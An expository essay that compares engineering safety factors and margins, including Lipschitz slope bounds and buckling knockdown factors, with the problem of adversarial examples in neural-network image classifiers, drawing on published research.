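# Safety margins, continuity and adversarial examples: can a neural network have a margin?

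## What does a safety factor assume about the system it protects?

A safety factor is the ratio of the load a system can bear to the greatest load its designers expect in use. If a steel beam will carry at most 100 kilonewtons (kN), about the weight of a ten-tonne lorry, and can bear 150 kN before it fails, its safety factor is 1.5. A safety margin is the distance between the conditions that designers expect in use and the nearest conditions that cause failure, which for this beam is 50 kN. The philosopher Hansson (2006) makes the same distinction in *Safe Design*, where a safety factor multiplies the expected load and a safety margin is added to it. Some margins have no natural expression as a ratio, such as the minimum distance that air traffic control keeps between aircraft.

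Neural networks are computer programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules that somebody wrote down. They classify images and write text, and people who rely on them would like the kind of assurance that a beam gives. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary July 2025 code for the most advanced AI models, developers incorporate a "safety margin" when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. That margin must allow for tests that fail to reveal everything a model can do and for safeguards that people get around, but the code does not specify a ratio, unit or distance for it.

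Adversarial examples make it doubtful that a neural network can have a margin in the engineer's sense. These are inputs that someone has altered slightly, using a computer search, to make a network err. A beam that held 100 kN but snapped under 100.01 kN would have no useful margin, whatever its average strength. Judging how serious this problem is for networks requires knowing what engineers assume about beams.

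### What the number has to cover

Builders have always added extra strength, but explicit numbers are fairly recent. Hansson traces the term "safety factor", through the Oxford English Dictionary, to an engineering manual of 1858, and reports that the German railway engineer A. Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for tension in the 1860s. Aircraft designers use smaller factors because extra strength adds weight. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) prescribes a factor of 1.5 for American transport aeroplanes, and the eCFR, its online edition, gives the same figure for rotorcraft. Engineers multiply the "limit load", the greatest load expected in service, by this factor.

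A factor belongs to one way of failing. Engineers may need one factor against permanent bending and another against fatigue, the slow cracking of metal under repeated loads, and a generous allowance for bending is no help to a part that cracks. Within a single mechanism, standard accounts of structural mechanics, as Hansson reports them, have the factor compensate for five sources of failure:

1. loads higher than the designer foresaw;
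2. material worse than the designer foresaw;
3. an imperfect theory of how the part fails;
4. ways of failing that nobody knows about;
5. human error, for example in the design.

Loads and materials vary, and an engineer can often describe the variation statistically, for example by measuring a few hundred steel samples and plotting the distribution. This description is less reliable at the extremes, where failures occur. Two standard probability distributions, the gamma and the lognormal, may fit the same test data equally well in the middle but differ greatly in the tails.

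Bad theory, unknown mechanisms and human error are a different kind of problem because they involve ignorance, which Hansson calls "genuine uncertainty" in his encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors*. Engineers can't find the probability that the theory of steel is wrong by testing samples of steel. Hansson adds that it is hard to see how a calculation could adjust for the possibility that it is itself mistaken. This is the main defence of safety factors against the complaint that they are a crude substitute for calculating probabilities properly. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that safety factors and probabilistic design complement each other, and that engineers need safety factors where they cannot assign a danger a meaningful probability.

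Modern codes often split the factor into parts, so that each part answers for something in particular. Clausen and Cantwell, in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, give a simplified form of the rule:

S × γ_S ≤ R / γ_R

S is the load, R is the resistance, and the two gammas are partial safety factors of at least 1. The engineer multiplies the load by γ_S, divides the resistance by γ_R, and checks that the structure still holds. With γ_S = 1.25 and γ_R = 1.2, the beam from the opening example just passes, because 100 × 1.25 and 150 / 1.2 both equal 125. The two factors multiply to the original 1.5. S and R are usually cautious values already, such as a level that the actual load will stay below 95% of the time.

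ECSS (2019), the European standards body for space hardware, defines a "model factor" to account for uncertainty about how well mathematical models represent the real structure. This works only if the models are roughly right to begin with. BSI's *Space engineering structural factors of safety for spaceflight hardware* lists among its assumptions that the design can be analysed with current engineering methods.

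A safety factor can also imply more certainty than the data support. Clausen and Cantwell give a hypothetical example in which rats tolerate 4 milligrams of a substance per kilogram of body weight without going blind. Under the customary division by 10 for the difference between rats and people, anything below 0.4 milligrams counts as safe for humans. A statistical analysis of the same evidence puts the highest harmless human dose anywhere from about 0.15 to 33 milligrams. The rule of thumb therefore permits some doses that the statistical analysis, at the chosen level of confidence, does not show to be safe. Treating those doses as safe relies on assumptions about how the system behaves between and beyond the tested points.

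### The premise about small changes

Toxicologists who divide a harmless dose by a safety factor assume, usually without saying so, that a smaller dose is never more dangerous than a larger one. Clausen and Cantwell call this the monotonicity assumption and note that toxicologists dispute it, since some report substances that cause more of a given harm at a low dose than at a higher one. Engineers make the same assumption about the beam when they infer that it bears 120 kN because it bears 150 kN.

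Monotonicity is enough when conditions vary along a single scale from safe to dangerous, but most real conditions don't. For example, a bridge might carry forty tonnes of traffic at its middle, or forty tonnes near one end in a crosswind, and neither load is simply a larger version of the other. An engineer who has tested the bridge under one and wants to trust it under the other needs a different assumption, roughly that similar conditions have similar effects.

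Holloway (1997) argues in *Why Engineers Should Consider Formal Methods* that smooth changes in a physical system's inputs usually produce smooth changes in its outputs, so engineers can test some inputs and work out the rest by interpolation (between the tested points) and extrapolation (beyond them). Software is discontinuous. A small change in an input can flip several decisions inside a program and change its output completely, so interpolating between tests is risky at best.

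Holloway lays this argument out in order to criticise what he calls a typical rationale for formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying programs and proving things about them. He and his colleagues had used the rationale themselves. It holds that software is discontinuous, that testing is therefore inadequate, and that formal methods are the best remaining hope. Holloway objects that this chain is needlessly complicated and that its last step begs the question, because it simply asserts that more rigour is more promising. He would rather argue that engineers use appropriate mathematics and that formal methods are the mathematics of software. Here he neither disputes nor establishes the contrast between physical systems and programs, but his account is good evidence that engineers held that premise. The word "most" in his version leaves room for exceptions, such as thin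 shells that buckle suddenly.

A stronger version of this argument appeared twelve years earlier in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). The computer scientist David Parnas had resigned from an advisory panel on the American missile defence programme because he thought its software could never be trustworthy. He wrote that a system described by continuous functions "can contain no hidden surprises", since small changes in inputs will always cause correspondingly small changes in outputs. He added that engineers must keep every component within its normal operating range and test that it stays there. Older digital machines were not continuous, but they had so few states that engineers could test them all. Software has far too many states for that, and no continuous function describes its behaviour.

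Parnas was right that continuity matters, but continuity alone does not guarantee that a small change in input causes a "correspondingly small" change in output. The lack of that guarantee is most of the problem in giving a neural network a safety margin.

### Continuity is too weak

A function is continuous at a point if its output can be kept as close as we like to its value there by keeping the input close enough. In symbols, f is continuous at x if for every tolerance ε > 0 there is a distance δ > 0 such that every input within δ of x gives an output within ε of f(x). An alarm that switches on when pressure reaches 80 is not continuous at 80. Its output is 1 at 80 but 0 at any pressure just below, such as 79.999, so no δ, however small, keeps the output within 1/2 of its value at 80.

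The definition of continuity requires only that some positive δ exists, however small. If an engineer needs the output to stay within one unit, δ might be a metre or a billionth of a metre, and the function is continuous in both cases.

What an engineer needs is a limit on steepness. A Lipschitz constant, after the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, is an upper bound on how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. A number L is a Lipschitz constant for f over some region if, for any two inputs x and y in that region,

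|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × d(x, y)

where d(x, y) is the distance between them. Any function with a Lipschitz constant is continuous. The reverse fails. The square root is continuous everywhere from zero upwards, yet moving from 0 to 0.0001 changes it by 0.01, a hundred times the step, and moving from 0 to 0.000001 changes it by a thousand times the step. Near zero no L is large enough.

The safe distance now follows in a few lines. Let g(x) be the reserve under conditions x: a number that is positive while the system works and reaches zero when it fails. Engineers test the system at a point x₀ and measure a reserve of m there. Suppose L is a Lipschitz constant for g. Then moving from x₀ to some other point x can use up at most L × d(x, x₀) of the reserve, so

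g(x) ≥ m − L × d(x, x₀)

The right-hand side is positive when d(x, x₀) < m/L, so every condition closer than that to the tested point is safe, even if nobody has tested it.

The beam is the simplest case. Its reserve is 150 kN minus the load, so each extra kilonewton of load reduces the reserve by one kilonewton, and L = 1. At the expected load of 100 kN, the reserve is 50 kN, and dividing it by L recovers the margin of 50 kN. The slope is easy to overlook here because only the load varies and dividing by 1 leaves the number unchanged.

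Two continuous systems can pass the same test with the same reserve of 5 and produce identical test reports, yet have different guaranteed distances. The guaranteed distance is 5 for a system whose slope is at most 1, but 0.05 for one where the only available bound on the slope is 100.

The number of tests a system needs depends on its slope and on how many inputs it has. Suppose one input can range over 100 units and every test finds a reserve of 5. With a slope of 1, each test covers 5 units on either side, so about ten tests cover the whole range. With a slope of 100, the same range takes about a thousand. If three inputs vary independently, and distance means the largest change in any one of them, the counts become about a thousand and about a billion. Engineers can rely on few tests because the slopes are gentle and few quantities matter.

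The nearest real failure may be much further away than m/L, because the bound assumes the steepest possible descent in the worst direction. If the bound holds only within some region, it gives no guarantee outside that region. This is the mathematical form of Parnas's condition about the normal operating range.

### Three requirements

A margin of this kind therefore needs a distance that captures what can vary, a bound on the slope, and a measured reserve.

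How engineers measure the distance between conditions determines which changes a safety margin covers. If they measure only load, in kilonewtons, then rust and frost count as no change, and a guarantee covering every change up to 50 kN does not protect against them. Unknown failure mechanisms often involve a quantity that nobody thought to include in the measurement.

Testing alone cannot give an upper bound on the slope. Two tests show how much the reserve changed between two points, which proves only that the slope somewhere between them is at least as steep as the average. They can't rule out a narrow dip in the reserve between those points. More tests shrink the gaps where a dip could go undetected but don't eliminate them. The upper bound has to come from theory. For a beam the theory is very good, because people understand how steel stretches, and the equations limit how fast stress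 can grow with load. Holloway's engineer relies on this theory when interpolating between tests.

The reserve, m, is the part that a test measures. It must be a reserve against the failure in question, and it must be measured on a scale. A test result recorded only as "passed" gives no value of m to divide by L.

The same formula shows roughly how much error in the theory a safety factor can absorb. Suppose engineers believe the slope is 1, measure a reserve of 50, and let conditions stray no more than 33 units from the test. Their safety factor is about 1.5. If the true slope is 1.4, the system still holds. If it is 100, the guarantee shrinks to half a unit and the safety factor gives practically no protection. A safety factor of the usual size therefore assumes that the theory is off by no more than tens of per cent, which is reasonable for steel.

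### The same terms in a neural network

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the input list has 150,528 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue at every pixel. The network multiplies these by numbers called weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through simple fixed functions, and repeats this over many layers. Training sets the weights. An image classifier outputs a score for each class it can recognise, such as "cat" or "lorry", and its answer is the class with the highest score.

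The gap between the top two scores is a natural reserve. If "cat" scores 12 and "dog", the runner-up, scores 7, the gap is 5. If the lead of "cat" over each other class can shrink by at most L per unit of change in the input, then no change smaller than 5/L can alter the answer. If instead each score can change by at most K per unit, the lead can shrink by up to 2K, because "cat" may fall while "dog" rises, and the safe distance is 5/(2K). A large reserve doesn't mean the answer is correct, since a network can also have one when it wrongly calls a lorry a cat.

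A large gap between a network's final scores doesn't guarantee a large margin, because the safe distance is the gap divided by the slope. Multiplying every score by ten raises the gap from 5 to 50, but it also multiplies the slope by ten, so the network becomes more confident while the safe distance stays the same.

Distance must be defined more carefully for a network than for a beam, because a perturbation (a change made to an input) may alter thousands of numbers at once. A norm is a rule for measuring the size of a perturbation. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single entry, and the L2 norm, or Euclidean length, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For example, a toy classifier might have two classes and 10,000 inputs, with a gap that is a weighted sum of the inputs and every weight equal to 0.01. If the gap starts at 5, lowering every input by 0.05 reduces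 it by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5, which leaves no reserve. That perturbation has size 0.05 in the L-infinity norm and 5 in the L2 norm. The classifier therefore has a slope of 100 and a safe distance of 0.05 in the L-infinity norm, but a slope of 1 and a safe distance of 5 in the L2 norm, so a figure for a network's robustness cannot be interpreted without knowing which norm was used.

In Holloway's contrast, an ordinary image classifier belongs with the physical systems, even though it is software. It computes its scores with additions, multiplications and continuous functions, and any combination of these is also continuous. Only the last step, choosing the highest score, is discontinuous. The network therefore meets the condition that, for Parnas, ruled out hidden surprises.

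One run of the network is enough to measure the reserve, but the slope is harder to determine because there is no counterpart to the theory of steel for it. Ordinary training adjusts millions of weights until the network gives the right answers on the training examples, and it sets no explicit limit on how steeply the scores may change between those examples.

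## How do engineers keep a margin where small causes have large effects?

Metal structures can fail abruptly too. An empty, upright drinks can may bear the weight of a careful adult and then crumple when somebody taps its side. Rockets and aircraft contain many similar thin-walled cylinders. Engineers put margins on them for decades before anyone could predict the load at which a particular cylinder would collapse. Abrupt failure alone therefore doesn't rule out a margin for a neural network, but how engineers got one for cylinders matters a good deal.

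### Why thin cylinders collapse early

Buckling is a change in which a loaded structure shifts, often suddenly, from one equilibrium shape to another. A flat plate buckles fairly harmlessly, because it bulges gradually and can go on taking more load. A thin-walled cylinder pressed from its ends usually snaps and loses much of its strength. Classical theory gives the stress (force per unit area) at which a perfect cylinder does this. NASA's *Buckling of Thin-Walled Circular Cylinders* (2020), the latest edition of a design guide from 1965, gives this formula for a typical metal:

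σ = 0.605 × E × t / r

E is the stiffness of the material, t the thickness of the wall and r the radius. For an aluminium cylinder with a radius of half a metre and a wall one millimetre thick, the stress is about 85 megapascals. Over the wall's whole cross-section, that is a load of about 266 kN, the weight of 27 tonnes. The cylinder's length does not affect the result unless it is very short or very long.

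Real cylinders buckled at much lower loads than the theory predicted. Aircraft designers began to use thin load-bearing shells in the late 1920s, and researchers who crushed such cylinders found that some buckled at as little as 10% of the theoretical load. The results also varied widely, even when the same researcher tested nominally identical cylinders.

Engineers took about twenty years to explain why cylinders buckled below the classical load. Theodore von Kármán and Hsue-shen Tsien showed that a cylinder can also be in equilibrium in a buckled shape at loads below the classical one. A small irregularity in the wall can make the cylinder buckle into such a shape before it reaches the classical load. In 1950 Donnell and Wan included these irregularities in the calculation and found that the peak load fell markedly as the irregularities grew. Imperfection sensitivity is the engineering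 term for how much small departures from the intended shape lower the buckling load.

Budiansky and Hutchinson, in *Buckling of circular cylindrical shells under axial compression*, describe a calculation by the Dutch engineer W. T. Koiter for a cylinder whose radius varies slightly and regularly along its length. Ripples with an amplitude of one wall thickness cut the load at which buckling starts to a fifth of the classical value. For the aluminium cylinder, whose wall is one millimetre thick, ripples of that amplitude would lower the load from 266 kN to about 53 kN. The cylinder therefore loses over 200 kN for a millimetre of ripple, whereas the beam in the previous section lost one kilonewton of reserve for each extra kilonewton of load.

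### The knockdown factor

Designers needed numbers long before they had this explanation. NASA reports that most buckling experiments from the mid-1930s to the late 1950s aimed to supply design data, not to find out why cylinders buckled. The result was the knockdown factor, a number below 1 by which engineers multiply the theoretical buckling load. They choose it so that the product lies below the loads at which test cylinders actually buckled. For plain metal cylinders under compression, the 2020 guide gives the same formula as the 1968 edition:

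γ = 1 − 0.901 × (1 − e^(−φ)), where φ = (1/16) × √(r/t)

For the aluminium cylinder, r/t is 500. Its square root is 22.4, so φ is about 1.40 and e^(−φ) is about 0.247. The factor γ is then 1 − 0.901 × 0.753, or about 0.32. The engineer therefore designs for a buckling load of about 86 kN instead of 266 kN.

The ordinary safety factor is applied on top of this. With a factor of 1.5, the greatest load the engineer may expect in service is 57 kN, just over a fifth of what theory predicts for a perfect cylinder. The knockdown factor corrects a known error in the theory, so the safety factor can cover unexpected loads and poor material. Thinner walls need a larger correction, with γ falling from about 0.58 when r/t is 100 to about 0.22 when it is 1,000.

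Most of the evidence behind the formula comes from about 200 compression tests between 1928 and 1960, on cylinders of aluminium, steel, duralumin and the plastic film Mylar. The formula applies only for r/t below 1,500. NASA also advises caution for cylinders longer than five times their radius, because nobody has tested the factor on them. For plain cylinders of materials that are stiffer in one direction than another, the guide recommends a slightly modified factor based on only twelve test cylinders, which is much weaker evidence, though a reader couldn't tell that from the factor alone.

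Even for plain metal cylinders, the lower bound doesn't hold for every test result. NASA calls it a good lower bound for "most" of the test data, and *Imperfection Sensitivity* (Bushnell, 2011) shows a design curve for the same kind of shell with about 5% of the test results below it.

### Whether the factor has a physical basis

Budiansky and Hutchinson, writing soon after the 1968 edition, noted that factors of 1/4 or 1/3 were typical for all but extremely thin shells. They asked whether these factors had any physical basis or were merely empirical lower bounds that would fall further as more data came in. That worry is fair for any bound based on the worst result so far, since a new test can lower the minimum but can't raise it. Koiter's calculation gave little reassurance, because the load at which buckling starts keeps falling towards a tenth of the classical value as the ripples grow,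 and nothing special happens at 1/4 or 1/3.

Budiansky and Hutchinson therefore worked out what the cylinder does after buckling starts. If buckling starts above roughly 0.3 of the classical stress, the cylinder is highly unstable and collapses. If it starts below that, the cylinder is only mildly unstable, or even stable, and can sometimes take more load. The usual factors sit close to this transition, which gives them some physical meaning. The two engineers still called their conclusions "mixed", because collapse at lower loads remained possible and their analysis couldn't explain why thinner shells do worse in tests. They suggested one might have to presume that large imperfections are more likely in thinner shells.

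Later tests mostly gave higher results. According to NASA, shells in high-precision tests commonly reach 70% to 90% of the classical load, and the old factors are often too cautious for modern aerospace shells. NASA tentatively attributes the improvement to more careful testing and to more careful manufacture, which produced rounder cylinders.

So a knockdown factor describes a particular population of cylinders, and it depends on how they were made and tested as well as on their shape. A factory with sloppier methods than those behind the test data could not rely on it.

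### What made this margin possible

Engineers used knockdown factors to set margins before they understood the failure mechanism. Now that they understand it, they can tell which new cylinders the old tests apply to and which features of a cylinder to measure.

Only a few features matter much, usually the shape of the wall most of all. In one set of studies that NASA describes, slightly uneven loading lowered the buckling load by 3% to 5% on its own, but by less than 1% once the calculation also included the measured dents. Engineers can map those dents, and cylinders made by the same process tend to share a pattern, which NASA calls an "imperfection signature". For example, a large tank assembled from eight curved panels would tend to be slightly oval and have eight ripples around its circumference, along with finer ripples in multiples of eight.

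When engineers have measured a shell's shape, its thickness and how the load enters it, computer simulations generally predict the buckling load to within 5%. The designers of the Space Shuttle's solid rocket boosters used this method and checked their calculations against a full-scale buckling test. They saved weight compared with using the old factor and still showed a positive margin.

Engineers can also choose a less sensitive structure. Ribs on the wall of a cylinder make it less vulnerable to small dents. Designers of cylinders with closely spaced ribs commonly use a factor of 0.65, the lowest result in a set of tests on such cylinders. Bushnell shows a glider making a tight turn with the skin on top of its wings visibly buckled. The wings don't fail, because strong internal spars take the load that the skin sheds.

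The condition that matters most for neural networks is that nobody chooses the dents, because an adversarial example is an imperfection that someone has searched for. Koiter's ripples have the shape of one of the cylinder's own buckling modes, the patterns into which a perfect cylinder would fold. NASA points out that the imperfections in real structures typically don't have these shapes. In the aluminium example, a cylinder with one millimetre of Koiter's ripple would start to buckle at about 53 kN, well below the 86 kN that the knockdown factor allows. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the cylinder might carry somewhat more before it collapsed, given what Budiansky and Hutchinson found about buckling at low loads. But a saboteur who knew the theory would look for shapes like this one, and 200 tests on cylinders that nobody had sabotaged would not reveal how much damage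 the saboteur could do.

### Programs that jump

A cylinder is sensitive to small dents, but engineers can measure them. Ordinary software can be worse because, as Parnas and Holloway both observed, it lacks the continuity engineers rely on when they interpolate between tests. Dutertre, Rushby and colleagues made the argument more specific in a 2008 paper on checking the software that monitors other systems for faults.

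Much of what a program can do depends on instructions of the form "if this holds, do that, otherwise do something else". The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of such choices. Fifty independent yes-or-no choices give about 1.1 quadrillion combinations, and a machine running a million tests a second would need about 36 years to try them all. Any feasible set of tests covers a tiny fraction of them. Dutertre, Rushby and colleagues conclude in *Formal Verification and Automated Testing for Diagnostic and Monitoring Systems* that a program's behaviour can change abruptly wherever it makes such a choice, which leaves testers with "no basis for extrapolating from examined to unexamined cases".

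A program with an "if" in it can still be continuous. *Continuity and Robustness of Programs* (Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman, 2012) shows that many everyday algorithms are, and sorting is its simplest example. A sorting program compares numbers and swaps them, so a tiny change in the input may send it down a different branch. Yet if each number in the list changes by at most 1, each entry in the sorted list also changes by at most 1. Sorting therefore has a Lipschitz constant of 1, a slope as gentle as the beam's.

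Branches don't make a program's output jump if they agree at the point where the program switches between them. One of their examples is a program that returns x/2 if x is greater than 2, and 11 − 5x otherwise. Both formulas give 1 at x = 2, and the steeper branch gives the whole program a Lipschitz constant of 5. If the 11 were a 12, the output would jump from 2 to 1 as x passed 2, and the program would have no Lipschitz constant.

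Chaudhuri and colleagues built a largely automatic system that checks this agreement at every branch and then extends the argument through loops. They tried it on 13 algorithms known to be continuous, and it proved the continuity of 11. Quick Sort, a widely used sorting method, was one of the two it couldn't handle. It found the best possible Lipschitz constant for 9 of the 11. For one route-finding algorithm on a network with N links, it proved a constant of N² where the true one is N. With a thousand links, that bound is valid but a thousand times too large, so a safe distance of m/L computed from it would be a thousand times too short.

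Whether a program is continuous also depends on the output in question. If two routes across a city both take thirty minutes, a one-second delay on one of them barely changes the shortest travel time, but it can change the recommended route completely. Similarly, a small change in an image classifier's scores can change its final answer when the top two scores are nearly equal.

Chaudhuri and colleagues concede that complete software systems are rarely continuous, and that often nobody would want them to be. Dick Hamlet, a software testing researcher, noted in *Continuity in Software Systems* (2002) that many useful applications are discontinuous by nature. For example, a program that decides whether a tax return is late should change its answer at the deadline, and smoothing out that jump would make the program wrong. Chaudhuri and colleagues also quote Hamlet as saying that it is "not possible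 in practice to mechanically test for continuity" in programs with loops.

Testing nevertheless works fairly well for ordinary software. *Proving Programs Continuous*, a short commentary published with the paper by Chaudhuri and colleagues, suggests that this is because programmers prefer abstractions that are easy to reason about, and so "naturally strive toward continuity". A square-root routine that is right for 10, 100 and 1,000 is probably right for the numbers between them, because hardly anyone would write one that wasn't. The commentary offers no measurements, but the explanation is plausible. It gives little reason to expect testing to work as well for neural networks, because programmers don't choose their weights.

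### Proof over all cases

Dutertre and colleagues recommend formal methods for programs whose output can jump when the input changes slightly, because a proof can cover every possible behaviour within a stated scope. They give the example of a program that divides by z + 2, where z = 3x + 6y − 1 and x and y can be any whole numbers. The program would crash if z + 2 were zero, and testing can't rule that out because there are infinitely many pairs of whole numbers to try. But z + 2 equals 3x + 6y + 1, which is always one more than a multiple of three and therefore never zero. This proof holds for every pair, however abruptly the program behaves elsewhere.

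The proof's conclusion is guaranteed only if its assumptions are true. For example, if x and y can be fractions, then x = −1/3 and y = 0 make the divisor zero. Dutertre and colleagues acknowledge that formal methods may also assume things about a program's surroundings, such as a correct compiler (the software that translates the program into machine instructions). They compare this to structural mechanics, which assumes properties of steel beams, and they recommend testing in the real environment to catch assumptions that fail. The calculations are also an obstacle, because almost all the logical problems involved are at least NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large instance in a reasonable time. For some problems, no general method can exist.

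Where small causes have large effects, engineers either take a lower bound from tests or prove something about every case. The bound from tests holds only if future cases come from the same kind of source as the tested ones. That is a reasonable assumption about dents from a well-run factory, but a poor one about inputs chosen by an attacker. A proof holds against attackers too, but it requires an exact statement of what must never happen, such as "the divisor is never zero". Nobody has an equally exact statement of which arrangements of pixels show a cat, which is a large part of why people train image classifiers on examples.

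## What do adversarial examples show about image classifiers?

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, that a network can recognise one photograph but fail to recognise another that nobody could tell apart from it. Until then, the usual expectation was that a network would recognise both.

*Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) traces research on fooling learning programs back to 2004, when researchers got spam past simple filters by altering the text of an email. An altered email could differ from the original in every character, whereas the image perturbations of 2013 were too small to see.

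Petersen and Zech (2025), in the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, count an altered image as an adversarial example only if a person would put it in the same class as the original. This excludes changes that really turn a 3 into an 8.

### The search

Szegedy and colleagues tested several networks, including some that classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, and AlexNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes and won the main image recognition contest of 2012. For each image, they picked a wrong class and searched for the smallest change, measured in the L2 norm, that would make the network choose that class. The search may miss the smallest change, so its result is an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error.

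The search succeeded on every image tested. For AlexNet, the root-mean-square perturbation averaged 0.0065 per colour value over 64 images, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). An ordinary image file stores each value as one of 256 levels, so 0.0065 is less than two levels. Across 150,528 values, this gives an L2 length of about 2.5, whereas two photographs whose values typically differ by 0.25 are about 97 apart. The published examples look like ordinary photographs, but AlexNet classified them all as ostriches.

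### The scores are continuous

The paper's abstract calls networks "fairly discontinuous", but a later section contains a proof that this is wrong if taken literally.

A network is a chain of layers, each with its own Lipschitz constant. If one layer stretches a change by at most a factor of 3 and the next by at most 10, together they stretch it by at most 30. For a layer that multiplies its inputs by weights, the constant is the greatest stretch those weights can produce. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, note that most of the simple functions between these layers have a constant of 1. The product of the constants is finite, so the scores are a continuous function of the image.

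Any classifier's final answer has to jump somewhere, for example partway through a gradual blend of a cat photograph into one of a dog. The jump is harmless if it happens where people can't tell which animal the blend shows either. Szegedy and colleagues found a jump within two brightness levels of a clear photograph, which is the sort of hidden surprise that Parnas thought continuity ruled out.

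### Why the slope bound is no help

Calculating a safe distance m/L for AlexNet requires a bound on its slope. Szegedy and colleagues computed a constant for each of its eight weight layers: 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4. Each constant is small, but their product is about 793,000, even without the layers that normalise the signals.

Suppose AlexNet scores "cat" 5 points above the runner-up. If the slope of each score is at most 793,000, the guaranteed safe distance is 5 divided by twice that number, or about 0.000003. Changing one colour value by one level moves the image by 0.0039, over a thousand times as far. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover any altered image that an ordinary file could hold.

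Szegedy and colleagues emphasise that a large bound doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist, although a small one would rule them out. For AlexNet, the guarantee ends at a distance of 0.000003 and the search found errors at about 2.5, so the distance to the nearest error for a typical image could be anywhere between the two, a nearly millionfold range.

The product bound is loose because it assumes that each layer passes on the change that the next layer stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux consider an idealised network in which the directions that the layers stretch most are random. There the bound overstates the maximum slope by a factor of about π for each pair of consecutive weight layers, or about 100 for a network with five weight layers. For their own copy of AlexNet, the bound was 36.2 million, which they think is probably well above the true value, and a more careful method lowered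 it to 5.45 million. They also prove that computing the maximum slope exactly is NP-hard even for a network with two layers.

Measuring the slope between pairs of inputs gives a lower bound on the steepest slope. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports an estimate of 0.0073 for AlexNet, found by dividing the change in output between two sample photographs by the distance between them. Papers scale their inputs differently, so the exact ratio between this figure and the bounds in the millions means little. Two photographs of different things rarely differ in exactly the direction to which a network is most sensitive, so comparing more pairs is a poor way to find a steep slope close to any one photograph.

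A bound that holds only near a particular image can be much tighter. Petersen and Zech point out that the usual bound for a whole network grows exponentially with the number of layers, while the slope around a given input may be much smaller. In *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, Avant and Morgansen (2021) computed local bounds for AlexNet and the larger VGG-16, and obtained longer guaranteed distances than earlier methods.

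Another objection is that a single constant describes the whole network, while the errors occur right beside particular images. Slides for a 2014 reading group, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, call the Lipschitz constant an unpersuasive explanation for this reason. I think a fair version of the objection is that a network could be very steep in a region that no photograph comes near.

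### Many small changes that add up

A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered an explanation of why networks are steep close to ordinary images. It starts with the simplest classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs.

Changing one input by a small amount ε changes the score by ε times the size of that input's weight. If the weight is 0.01 and ε is one brightness level, 1/255, the score moves by about 0.00004, which is nothing. But an attacker can change every input at once, raising some and lowering others so that every contribution pushes the score the same way. The total shift is then ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or

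shift = ε × (average absolute weight) × (number of inputs)

For a photograph with 150,528 inputs and an average absolute weight of 0.01, the absolute weights sum to about 1,505. Changing each colour value by one level, the smallest change that an ordinary image file can record, can therefore shift the score by 1,505/255, or about 5.9, which is enough to eliminate a lead of 5. A 28 by 28 greyscale digit has only 784 inputs, so with the same average weight the shift would be 0.03.

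The perturbation has an L-infinity norm of 1/255 in both cases, regardless of the number of inputs, but its effect grows with that number. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out.

For a linear classifier, m/L is the actual distance to failure as well as a guarantee. In *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin derive, for a range of norms, that the smallest change that closes the gap between two classes is the gap divided by the slope. Here that is 5/1,505, or about 0.0033, which is less than one brightness level. So this classifier has almost no margin, although each of its weights is tiny.

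Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough. Many deep networks use a function called a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, so the whole network consists of linear pieces joined together. Designers favour functions like this because they make networks easier to train.

To test the idea, the researchers measured the slope at each image and chose the perturbation as if the network were linear. A perturbation equivalent to one brightness level changed how GoogLeNet, a Google image classifier, labelled a photograph. A maxout network misclassified 89.4% of MNIST digits altered by a perturbation of size 0.25, with an average confidence of 97.6%. That perturbation was much larger, but the digits are almost pure black and white and people could still read them easily. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour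 photographs, a similar network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images at a perturbation size of 0.1.

The confidence figures show that these networks scored the wrong answer far above the alternatives, so the gap between scores is not a reliable warning of error. The gap looked like a large safety margin, whereas a beam near its limit has little reserve left.

Goodfellow and colleagues also moved an image steadily along the harmful direction and plotted the classifier's scores, which changed in nearly straight lines. The classifier kept giving the wrong answer over a wide range. At least along the direction they tested, this is evidence against the earlier idea that adversarial examples lie scattered finely among correctly classified images, like rational numbers among the reals.

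### What the linear explanation misses

The arithmetic is right, but it may explain less than it seems to. Suppose we split every pixel of a picture into four identical pixels and give each copy the original pixel's weight. The attacker can now shift the score four times as far, but the original lead is also four times as large, so the attacker needs the same ε. Having many inputs is therefore not enough to make a classifier vulnerable to small changes. The weights must also respond more strongly to the attacker's pattern than to whatever distinguishes a cat from a dog.

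Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, call the formal argument unconvincing and describe classes of images on which linear classifiers don't suffer from adversarial examples. They also observe that the adversarial digits for a linear classifier look very different from the adversarial photographs for GoogLeNet. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained that linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and raising its error rate from 1.6% to 99% took a perturbation of 0.25.

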